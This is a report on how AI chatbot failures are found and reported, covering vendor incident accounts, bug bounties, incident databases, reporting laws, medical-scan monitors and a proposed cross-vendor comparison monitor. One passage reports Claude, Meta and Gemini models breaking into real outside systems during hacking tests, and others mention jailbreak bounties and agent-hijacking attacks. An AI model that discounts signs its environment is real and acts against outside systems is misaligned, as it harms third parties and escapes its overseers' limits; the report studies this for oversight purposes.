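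Anthropic finished rolling out the fix for the server fault to its own platforms on September 16. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on September 17.

Other kinds of comparison helped Anthropic diagnose some of these faults. For the compiler fault, engineers ran a short piece of code on ordinary processors and on the specialised chips that run Claude. Only the ordinary processors gave correct results. This is close to McKeeman's method, with two kinds of hardware in place of two compilers. To find the effect of the instruction to be brief, the engineers removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and compared the scores. One evaluation showed a 3% drop.

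Anthropic also asked two of its models to review the code that had caused the forgetfulness. Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This was only one bug, though, and Anthropic already knew it was there.

Customers could have made a more revealing comparison in 2025, because Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude. The corrupted output appeared only on Anthropic's own service. The server fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in its worst hour, but never more than 0.18% of those made through Amazon. A customer who repeatedly sent the same prompts to Claude through both Anthropic and Amazon could have compared the same model with and largely without the fault. Anthropic does not report that anyone did this.

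Complaints don't always lead to a large fault. In autumn 2025, a growing number of users reported that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, had got worse, although the company's own use and main product figures showed no decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation. Engineers tested successive versions of the program and two months of changes to its instructions, moved OpenAI's staff to the same setup as outside users, and began sorting through more than 100 user reports a day. They found several small problems but no single cause that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, for example, and a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-answer. The team fixed some of the problems within the week, and other repairs were still to come when it published its account.

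OpenAI also traced its models' overuse of the word "goblin" back through several versions. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, so the company counted its verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The company found the cause only after a later model used the word even more. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", because its training had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, about four months after the first count, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too.

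In that investigation, OpenAI considered whether the word "goblin" was spreading across the internet. It rejected the idea because the word was concentrated in one personality's replies. Counting the word in Claude's and Gemini's replies would have been another check, since a general trend should have affected those models too.

### Comparing a product with its past and with its rivals

Someone who complains that a chatbot has got worse is comparing its current answers with their memory of earlier ones. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) raises the possibility that users had become used to Claude and begun to notice flaws that were always there. Some users offered better evidence by posting old and new outputs side by side.

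Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, analyzed months of logs from Claude Code. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she found the agent went from reading many files before changing anything to editing almost at once between late February and early March. It also made more mistakes and needed more intervention. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* adds that she had seen better performance in January and said the same prompt would reproduce the problem. Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because the company had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning but had not reduced it.

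Anthropic's later account supports the general complaint but does not settle this dispute. Anthropic made the earliest of its three changes on March 4, so none of them explains a decline in February. In early February it had begun letting the model decide how much to reason on each task. That might explain the decline, but logs that show a change in a product's behaviour may not show the cause.

Some users compared products from rival vendors. In *GPT 5 & 5.1 (and 5.2) Codex quality degrading over last month*, a discussion on OpenAI's own forum, one user reports stopping Codex after it searched aimlessly through a program for five minutes, while Claude, Gemini and the coding tool Cursor handled the same prompt in two. In another post there, *Need to have serious discussion with the $200/month plan*, a user who had started using Claude to correct GPT-5.5's errors asked OpenAI to investigate.

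These comparisons could reveal a failure to its vendor, but the first user posted neither the prompt nor the program, so OpenAI could not have repeated the test. That user decided to leave Codex "on the shelf". Switching products solves the user's problem, but the vendor learns only that a customer left. Another person in the same discussion, who had complained of erratic results, later got much more consistent ones by starting every task with the same detailed instructions, so part of the trouble may have come from how people set up their work.

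The vendors' accounts don't mention rivals, but this is weaker evidence against comparing rival systems than it seems. All the faults above were changes, so the natural comparison was with an earlier version of the same product. If ChatGPT has always accepted a false figure for the Isa allowance, users have no better version to remember, and no wave of complaints will follow a release. A rival's answer is most useful for these long-standing errors, which are also the least likely to appear in vendors' accounts.

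### What bug bounties pay for

In a bug bounty, a vendor pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The rules set the scope (the kinds of flaw that qualify), the proof a report must contain and the size of the reward. Usually only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, and the vendor often restricts what that person may publish.

Most bounties are for security flaws, such as a way to read other customers' data, but they can cover other failures. In 2021 Twitter, now X, offered prizes for demonstrating bias in the software that cropped users' photographs. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500 for showing that the software favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces. He generated artificial faces, altered them and compared the software's scores before and after. The contest lasted about a week and concerned one narrow tool whose code Twitter had published. But Twitter paid for evidence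 of a pattern of bad results, which a vendor would also want from people who compare chatbots.

The AI companies' bounties have larger rewards and exclude ordinary wrong answers.

| Programme | Highest advertised reward | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | $172,000 | Security vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | Misuse of AI agents, leaks of company secrets, threats to accounts |
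| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (private, 2025) | $25,000 | A general failure of GPT-5's safeguards |
| Anthropic, safeguards (by invitation, 2025) | $25,000 | A general failure of Claude's safeguards against help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Google, AI products (from 2025) | $30,000 | Harmful actions by AI tools, theft of data and similar security flaws |

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the highest figure, which applies only to exceptional critical findings. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers because they are rarely separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly. Google gives a similar reason and asks people to report bad content through the product's feedback button.

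OpenAI's safety bounty, which opened in 2026, accepts some failures that are not security flaws. It excludes replies that break OpenAI's content rules but cause no demonstrable harm. Other flaws are considered case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. A false statement about who is owed flight compensation could cost a traveller money, but it would be hard to propose a specific remedy for whatever in the model's training produced it.

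Having to show that a problem recurs is another obstacle. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's top safety reward is for severe problems that occur consistently, and that the amount is at the company's discretion. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* says that attacks in which hostile text takes control of an AI agent must work in at least half of all attempts. This threshold makes sense for deliberate attacks, but it would exclude many of the faults that users report. Claude's server fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If every request had carried the same risk, a person repeating a prompt 100 times would have had a 55% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

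OpenAI also runs private bounties for particular kinds of harm, which researchers must apply to join, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that defeated the safeguards on all ten of its test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. Secrecy is reasonable for information about weapons, but an agreement that covered all findings could prevent participants from warning other vendors, such as Anthropic if the same prompt worked on Claude.

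Paying for ordinary errors would be expensive. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025. If each had asked one factual question a week and 1% of the answers had been wrong, a reward of $10 per error would have cost up to $50 million a week. Google paid $17 million in bounties of every kind in all of 2025.

Paying only the first person to report an error would save money, but it would also discard information about how common the error is. A bounty programme treats two hundred reports of the same wrong answer as duplicates, even though receiving that many suggests the error is common. Anthropic opened its 2025 investigation because complaints about Claude were becoming more frequent and did not stop.

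Rewards also attract bad reports. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, describes many poorly researched reports written with AI, which make it harder for technology companies to find real vulnerabilities. Google froze its bounty for open-source software. Reports of conflicting chatbot answers would be even easier to produce in bulk, since a program could ask two products thousands of questions and submit every difference. A vendor would need each report to include outside evidence of the right answer, or its staff would have to judge every conflict themselves.

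### Sending one report to every vendor

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in 2025 by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues from software security, law, machine learning and other fields, argues that AI companies lag far behind the software industry in handling reports from outsiders. It makes three proposals for a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI.

A standard flaw report would identify the system and its version, record when the flaw occurred, describe how to reproduce it and name the policy it breaks. It would also estimate how serious and common the flaw is. Reports like this would have prevented some of the arguments that followed the audits, including one over whether Full Fact had tested current models. Someone reporting a conflict between two chatbots would also need to include the second chatbot's answer and the evidence that settled the question.

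**Legal protection**, often called a safe harbour, would stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts for testing products in good faith. Companies' terms of service often prohibit the testing that finds serious flaws, so researchers who report a flaw may be admitting that they broke the rules. A researcher who sends two chatbots thousands of automated questions might run this risk, though someone who just asks them about an Isa does not.

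A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose product might have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues consider this urgent because methods of defeating one company's safeguards often work on other companies' products. The same argument applies to shared errors. If a user finds that ChatGPT and Gemini give the same wrong rule about flight compensation, a report sent through OpenAI's feedback button will not reach Google.

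Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI research, but it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts more kinds of flaws than its security bounty, but far fewer than Longpre and colleagues want.

There is at least one precedent for sending a report of AI flaws to several vendors. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software vulnerabilities for decades, published a note about weaknesses in the safeguards of several companies' chatbots. The centre's notes list each vendor separately as affected, not affected or unknown. A vendor that missed the original report can therefore see that a rival had the flaw, and readers can distinguish products found to be unaffected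 from those whose status is unknown. There seems to be no comparable service for reporting wrong answers.

### What incident databases record

An incident database collects cases in which deployed AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

The AI Incident Database began in 2020 and has more than a thousand incidents. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article. Editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one, and they record who allegedly developed the system, who used it and who was harmed. Some entries are also classified by type of harm or probable technical cause. The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. Its software finds news articles about relevant events, groups articles about the same event and classifies the events by features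 such as severity, industry and kind of harm. It also separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where harm could plausibly occur.

Both databases depend mainly on the press, so they leave out failures that no journalist covered. They also miss most of the errors that people catch by comparing AI systems. Suppose a saver sees ChatGPT and Gemini give different Isa allowances, looks up the limit and invests the right amount. No harm results, so there is no incident to record. A database of harms therefore can't show how often comparison prevents them.

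Incident counts also don't measure how often a system fails. If a database held 50 incidents involving ChatGPT and 10 involving Claude, but ChatGPT had ten times as many users, ChatGPT's rate per user would be half of Claude's. Famous products also get more press coverage, and a single entry may concern one person or millions. The flattering GPT-4o update and Allan Brooks's three weeks of false encouragement could each be one entry. A rising total might mean that AI is failing more often, that more people use it or that journalists have become more interested.

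Entries can name several products that failed in the same way. The OECD's entry on the BBC journalist's invented blog post, for example, names both ChatGPT and Gemini in its title. But neither database has a standard field for rival products that someone tested and found free of the fault. An editor could mention such a test in the description, but readers couldn't reliably search for it there. So if an entry names only ChatGPT, a reader can't tell whether Gemini passed the same test or nobody tested it. Adding the status list that CERT uses would solve this with little effort, provided that the people who submit incidents do the tests.

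The AI Incident Database groups similar events as variants of one incident, but only if they involve the same AI system. The same mistake by a rival's product would normally be recorded as a separate incident, and someone would have to notice the resemblance and link the two.

### Failures that companies must report by law

Two laws now require developers of the most powerful models to report some failures to a government.

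| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California's SB 53, frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |
| What developers must report | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment | Critical safety incidents: stolen or altered models or loss of control that cause injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer by a model |
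| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

A voluntary code of practice gives more precise deadlines for the EU duty, from two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure to 15 days for most other harms. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Amendments agreed in 2026 postpone the rules for these systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so this duty has little practical effect yet.

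A wrong Isa allowance or registration deadline falls far below these thresholds. Even the GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified unless someone had linked it to a death or a serious injury. A disagreement between two chatbots would not qualify either, because the laws concern harm that has already happened or dangerous behaviour by a model.

The reports are of limited use to rival vendors too. California exempts them from its public records law, and starting in 2027 it will publish only anonymous annual summaries. A rival may learn from a summary that some company's model had a certain kind of failure, but not enough to rerun the test. SB 53 also requires the state to accept reports from members of the public, who could in principle report the same problem in several companies' models, though the incident would still have to meet the law's definition.

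### Whether one company's disclosure led others to look

In 2026 three vendors disclosed similar failures within about six weeks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, disclosed between July 30 and September 9, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In August CNN reported that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during testing, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

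Anthropic's first disclosure may have led Meta and Google to search their own test records. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Either company might already have known about its case, or might have heard from the business whose systems its model had entered. Journalists who had covered Anthropic's disclosure may also have started asking other vendors about similar cases. The most useful evidence would be when and why Meta and Google began their searches.

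If one disclosure did prompt the others, the companies benefited from comparison without giving two models the same input. They needed only a description of the failure that was specific enough for another company to look for it. A vendor that read Anthropic's account could check whether its own test environments had internet access and whether its models' activity logs included any outside addresses. An announcement that Claude had "behaved unexpectedly in testing" would not have helped the vendor decide what to check.

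California law would probably not have required these disclosures, because a break-in that injures nobody is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment by its models. The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring them, since it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. But these reports go to the AI Office, and a rival would learn of one only if the office or the company published it.

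Vendors could also help by announcing when they search their records for such break-ins and find none. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a company that has reported no break-ins found none or never checked.

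## Comparison as part of routine monitoring

Bounties and legal reports uncover few ordinary wrong answers, so people have to search for them. Researchers and hospitals have begun to do this for AI products that check medical scans for signs of disease. Users usually can't inspect the internal workings of these products, but a hospital can run other models on the same scan and compare the results.

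### A monitor for brain-scan software

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product, whose maker does not disclose its design or training data. For the monitor, the researchers trained five neural networks of varying design to do the same task, using a public collection of 18,370 scans. Each network judges a scan separately, and the monitor counts how many of the five agree with the product.

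The researchers tested it on 2,919 stored scans for which they knew the right diagnosis.

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagrees | 848 | 454 |

Comparison exposed 454 of the product's 592 errors, or 77%. On the other 138, all five networks made the same mistake. Fang and colleagues describe these shared errors as a small percentage of cases (4%), but they make up 23% of the product's errors. The published counts also imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in the test, and that all five networks missed 117 of these. The shared errors mostly involved very subtle bleeds or features that look like bleeding, and Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong result could give doctors false confidence.

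If the monitor had raised an alert whenever any network disagreed with the product, radiologists would have had to look more closely at 1,302 scans, 45% of the total, and only 35% of the alerts would have been correct. The monitor therefore warns the radiologist only if at most two of the five networks agree with a reported bleed, or if all five disagree with a report of no bleed. The researchers set these thresholds with expert radiologists, using the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, so they needed graded scans before the monitor could give useful warnings.

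The table shows the effect of the warnings for three groups of patients. The gain is the relative increase in the product's accuracy if radiologists correct every error the monitor warns them about.

| Patients with a bleed | Product reports a bleed: gain | False alarms | Product reports no bleed: gain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
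| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings about "no bleed" results are worthwhile only in the 30% group. This conclusion gives a percentage point of accuracy about the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms. But a missed bleed can kill a patient, whereas a false alarm means a radiologist has to look at the scan again, so a hospital could reasonably accept many more false alarms than this weighting allows.

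The monitor also needs labelled scans for every new task. It worked best with four or five networks. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that training on a quarter of the scans gave nearly the best performance. In a policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) report that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race. It is also uncertain how independent the monitor is of the product, which may have been trained on the same public collection of scans.

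### Other monitors in hospitals

Fang and colleagues used stored scans, but a simpler system has run continuously in hospitals. In *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)*, Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) point out that most customers can't measure a commercial product's performance and have to rely on the vendor. Over nine months, their system checked a bleed detector on about 16,000 brain scans from eighteen hospitals. Five small language models read each radiologist's written report, and when at least three gave the same reading, the system compared it with the product's finding. The radiologist therefore supplied the second opinion, and the language models only converted it into a form that software could compare. Some models had difficulty even with this, and the team removed the weakest.

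*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on 332,809 scans from 37 American practices. The odds of a false alarm from the product were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, and nearly four times as high when the image contained artifacts. These patterns help a vendor more than a list of separate errors because they suggest where to look for the cause.

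These two systems have to wait for the radiologist's report. A chatbot's vendor gets no equivalent, since nobody records the right answer after a saver asks about an Isa. A chatbot monitor would therefore work more like the five networks, with a separate step to find out which answer was right.

Practical experience is scarce. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mayo Clinic's monitoring of 17 algorithms it developed itself, and notes that few such accounts exist. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations outside medicine can reliably assess the quality of language models' outputs in use, beyond basic error rates and response times.

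### Eight steps for a chatbot

A monitor for a chatbot could work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of real questions and the product's answers.
2. Remove personal data.
3. Put each question to one or more independent products, recording the date and version.
4. Compare the meanings of the answers.
5. Set aside differences that are not disagreements.
6. Adjudicate the remaining conflicts using outside evidence.
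7. Estimate the error rates, with the help of a random sample of answers on which the products agreed.
8. Notify every vendor whose product was wrong.

The monitor can sample some kinds of questions more often than others. If errors about tax and medicine do the most harm, it could sample those questions at ten times the normal rate and give each one a tenth of the normal weight when estimating the overall error rate.

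Removing personal data from a user's question can also remove the mistake in it. For example, a filter that deleted every sum of money would remove the mistake from "How should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" Names and account numbers can usually be removed, but a person or a carefully tested program has to check that the shortened question still has the same answer. If it doesn't, the operator should drop the question or compare the answers on its own computers.

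For step 4, software can list the factual claims in each answer and use a language model to find which ones conflict. Grynets and colleagues advise choosing a judge model from a different family than the model under test when comparing vendors, because judges tend to favour their own outputs. To save money, an operator with access to an open model could use cross-model perplexity to choose which answers to compare in full.

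Step 5 can greatly reduce the work. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, an AI product's results conflicted with the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 examinations. In 206 of those, the conflicts involved only findings that required no action or did not affect the patient's risk category. Setting these aside would have removed 38% of the conflicts. A radiologist who reviewed the conflicts sided with the original report in all but two, so they were far more useful for finding the product's mistakes than the doctors'.

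Questions of interpretation, which can have several defensible answers, need different treatment. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes four language models labelling public comments on policy. Each model receives the others' labels and may revise its own, and people then concentrate on the comments where the models still differ. This suits questions of interpretation, but on a factual question a model might replace its correct answer with another model's wrong one. For factual questions, the monitor should therefore keep the original answers and send any conflict between them to adjudication.

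The adjudicator should not know which product gave which answer, and should look for the most authoritative source, such as the tax authority's page on Isas. Step 8 then also covers rivals. The operator would already have paid for the evidence, so sending it on would cost little.

### What the alerts contain

Suppose a vendor samples 10,000 of its chatbot's answers, of which 5% are wrong. Comparison with a second product flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

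| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 950 | 1,300 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 8,550 | 8,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 350 of the 1,300 alerts (27%) are real failures of the vendor's chatbot. Some of the other 950 are still useful because they reveal errors by the second product. If 300 did, half of all the alerts would reveal a failure by one product or the other.

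False alarms make up a larger share of the alerts as the chatbot improves. If only 1% of its answers were wrong and the flagging rates stayed the same, the vendor's staff would have to check 1,060 alerts to find 70 errors. They might then start dismissing alerts without checking them properly.

Another 150 errors remain among the 8,700 answers that raised no alert. A vendor that looked only at alerts would know of 350 errors and might report an error rate of 3.5% instead of 5%. To estimate the rest, it also has to check a random sample of the unflagged answers. A sample of 500 would contain about nine errors, which suggests about 157 among all 8,700, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 300.

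Checking answers on which the chatbots agree is tedious. At ten minutes per answer, staff checking alerts would find a real failure about every 37 minutes, while those checking unflagged answers would find one about every ten hours. A manager under pressure would be tempted to cancel the second task, but the vendor needs it to tell a chatbot that rarely makes mistakes from one that makes the same mistakes as its rival.

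Comparison is better for finding errors than for estimating how common they are. Checking all 1,300 alerts and 500 unflagged answers would find about 359 errors, while checking 1,800 answers at random would find only about 90. Both methods would estimate the overall error rate to within about one percentage point. A vendor that only wants to know the rate could skip the comparison, but one that wants failures to repair would find about four times as many with the same number of checks.

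Automatic labels can help count errors if they are accurate enough. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from another language model, and gets tighter error bounds when that model is more accurate. The flags in the example would be poor labels because they are wrong on 11% of answers (950 false alarms and 150 missed errors). Treating each flag as an error and correcting the total from a human sample would therefore be less precise than using the human sample alone. Even with ideal weighting, the flags would reduce the number of human checks needed by only about 15%.

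*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a deployed system that measures how much of a platform's content breaks its rules. A language model labels a sample of the content, and the operators release the resulting estimate only if the model's labels stay close enough to the majority verdicts of three human reviewers. A chatbot vendor could require the same check before publishing an error rate based on an AI judge.

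### Finding the errors that products share

Checking answers on which AI systems agree has a parallel in medicine. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses products that would clear normal X-rays without a radiologist. Because nobody would routinely check those X-rays, the paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection. It says that adverse event reports would probably not be enough, since people rarely report problems with medical devices.

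As another check, the monitor can mix questions with known answers in with real ones and record how often comparison flags the chatbot's mistakes on them. If it flags 70 of 100 known mistakes, it probably catches about 70% of real ones, and the 350 real failures found among the alerts imply about 500 errors in total. The uncertainty in that 70% alone means the total could be anywhere from about 440 to 580. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would have to answer about 2,000 such questions to make 100 mistakes. The questions also have to resemble what people really ask, or the catch rate won't apply to real questions.

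Known answers can also be wrong, which is another reason to recheck the answer key when several products contradict it. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a GPT model and a Gemini model checked whether summaries contained invented content. When the two agreed but the data set's label differed, human adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one data set and 87% on another.

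Complement pairs, which ask about a claim and its opposite separately, can prove without an answer key that some of the answers two models agree on are wrong. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues on three data sets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims on which two models agreed were false, depending on the data set, but contradictions alone could prove a rate of only 2% to 11%. A monitor that used only complement pairs would therefore miss most shared errors.

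The monitor can also look first at the agreed answers most likely to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on models' internal activity to rank the claims that two models both accepted. Between 31% and 48% of the claims in its top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. A detector that read only one model worked just as well, so a vendor could use this method without access to its rival's internals. However, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65 on data sets it had not been trained on. The vendor would still need a random sample to estimate the error rate, because the top-ranked answers are wrong more often than the rest.

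### Who could run the monitor

The operator needs access to real questions, a reason to look for errors and enough independence to report what it finds.

| Operator | Access | Incentive | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | All its users' questions, subject to privacy rules, and its own version records | Strong for repairing its product, weak for publishing errors | Low |
| Business customer | Its own staff's questions and the products it pays for | Strong, since it bears the cost of errors, but budgets are limited | Fairly high |
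| Independent body | Public products and whatever customers or vendors share | Depends on its purpose and funding | High, if vendors do not control its funding |
| Regulator | Potentially broad, if the law lets it demand records | Public safety, within its legal duties and staffing | High |

The vendor has the best access to the model and is the only one that can repair it. But the vendor would be grading its own product, and a published count of errors would help its competitors.

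Customers have less to hide, and an employer that already pays for ChatGPT and Gemini could probably start comparing them sooner than anyone else. But if it sampled 200 answers a month, at the rates in the example it would find only about seven of its main chatbot's errors, too few to show a pattern. Several customers would have to pool their results to see one. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends something like this for hospitals in draft guidance. Hospitals would share audit findings across the National Health Service (NHS) and use a registry to find other hospitals with the same product.

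People who notice errors also need protection. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, describes a session at the European Congress of Radiology about letting radiologists reject AI findings within their usual software. Some in the audience worried that disagreeing with the AI could be used against them. Sergey Morozov, a speaker, added that someone would have to check the rejected findings. An employer that monitors chatbots would face both problems if staff feared that reporting a wrong answer would draw attention to their own work.

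Fang and colleagues argue in their policy brief that monitoring cannot be left to individual hospitals. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to support monitoring as a condition of deployment. They also suggest that an independent body may have to oversee it, because vendors are reluctant to reveal how their models work. For radiology, they propose the American College of Radiology, which accredits imaging centres. The college already has a monitoring programme called Assess-AI and a quality scheme for hospitals, according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*.

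Chatbots have no equivalent of the college, and a regulator would struggle to judge answers on every subject. It seems more practical for vendors and large customers to run the comparisons, and for an independent body to check a random sample of their verdicts and keep a secret set of questions with known answers. A regulator could then require the monitoring without running it.

### Privacy, contracts, cost and changing products

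Sending a user's question to a rival discloses it to another company. Removing names helps, but a description of a rare illness in a small town may still identify someone. One solution is to run the rival's software where the data is already held. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated this at two NHS trusts. Two companies' chest X-ray products ran on computers inside the hospitals, and only aggregated results were sent out. The vendors of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not generally let customers install their models this way, so an operator with sensitive questions might have to use an open model as the second system.

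The NHS trial did not compare the two products' findings, although both processed the same X-rays. Each product had its own list of abnormalities, and the researchers did not try to match the lists. They also extracted one site's records too late to analyse the product's outputs there, because the platform kept raw records for only 30 days. Privacy rules often favour short retention, but a vendor investigating an error needs the original question and answer. The operator could keep records of unresolved conflicts longer and delete the rest on schedule.

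Contracts may limit what an operator can do. AI companies' terms have commonly barred customers from using a model's outputs to develop a competing one, in addition to the restrictions on testing that worry outside researchers. Comparing answers is a different activity, but training a chatbot on a rival's answer whenever the two conflict might break such a term. Data licences can also be an obstacle. The public scans that Fang and colleagues used are only for academic and other non-commercial purposes, so a company would need permission to sell a monitor trained on them.

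Human checking is probably the main expense. At ten minutes each, the 1,800 checks in the example would take 300 hours. Automatic judging is cheaper, but Grynets and colleagues found that 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the code conversion they were assessing. This is a reason to judge a sample of answers instead of all of them.

Products also change while the monitor is running. AuntMinnie's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* reports that version 1.4 of a heart-scan product gave systematically lower scores for calcium in the arteries than version 1.3, which it had replaced at one hospital. The radiologists mostly preferred the old version, and the hospital is not relying on the new one. They could compare the two because they knew which version had produced each score. A chatbot may change without notice, so the monitor should ask all the products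 each question at nearly the same time and regularly repeat a fixed set of questions.

A third product helps show which one has changed. Suppose ChatGPT's rate of conflict with both Gemini and Claude rises from 13% to 16% in a week, while Gemini and Claude conflict with each other as often as before. Then ChatGPT has probably changed. The change could be an improvement, if ChatGPT has stopped making an error that the others share, so someone has to adjudicate the new conflicts before raising an alarm.

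### When vendors copy one another

A vendor could train its chatbot to give the same answers as its rival, which would stop the alerts without establishing which answers are right. Systems A and B, which err on 8% and 6% of yes/no questions with an error correlation of 0.3, illustrate the damage this would do.

| Out of 1,000 yes/no questions | Before any repair | A copies B's answer in every conflict | A corrects the errors that adjudication finds |
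|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 80 | 60 | 24 |
| B wrong | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Disagreements | 92 | 0 | 36 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2.7% | 6.0% | 2.5% |

Copying improves A, so a vendor might be satisfied with it, but it also replaces 36 of A's right answers with B's errors. All 60 of A's remaining errors are now false agreements. With adjudication, A would make 24 errors instead of 60, and B's vendor could learn of 36 failures in B.

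This can happen unintentionally if an engineer treats the rival's answer as correct to save time, or a manager sets a target for reducing disagreements. GnuTLS's developers did something similar when they removed a security check that rival programs lacked. Training a chatbot to avoid contradicting itself could likewise stop complement pairs from revealing its errors without correcting them.

The last row of the table shows how a monitor could detect copying. The share of agreed answers that are wrong more than doubles when A copies B, but falls slightly when A makes real corrections. If A's vendor had copied B, an operator that checked 1,000 agreed answers before the repair and 1,000 after it would expect to find about 27 errors in the first sample and 60 in the second. An operator that counted only conflicts would see perfect agreement and might conclude that the repair had worked.

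The operator can also make it harder for vendors to copy a rival's answers. When it reports an error, it can send the vendor the question and the official source that settles it, but not the rival's answer. It can test repairs on new questions of the same kind, whose answers the vendor has not seen. It should not reward vendors for reducing disagreement, since copying is the easiest way to do that.

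Human reviewers can lose their independence in a similar way. At one of the two sites in the NHS trial, readers accepted the AI's findings more often as the sessions went on. The X-rays came from a fixed random sample and neither product received an update, so Luis and colleagues suspect that these readers were becoming too trusting. A hospital that measured its AI by how often staff accepted the results would have recorded an improvement. To guard against this, an operator can have some adjudicators use the sources to answer a question before they see any chatbot's answer.
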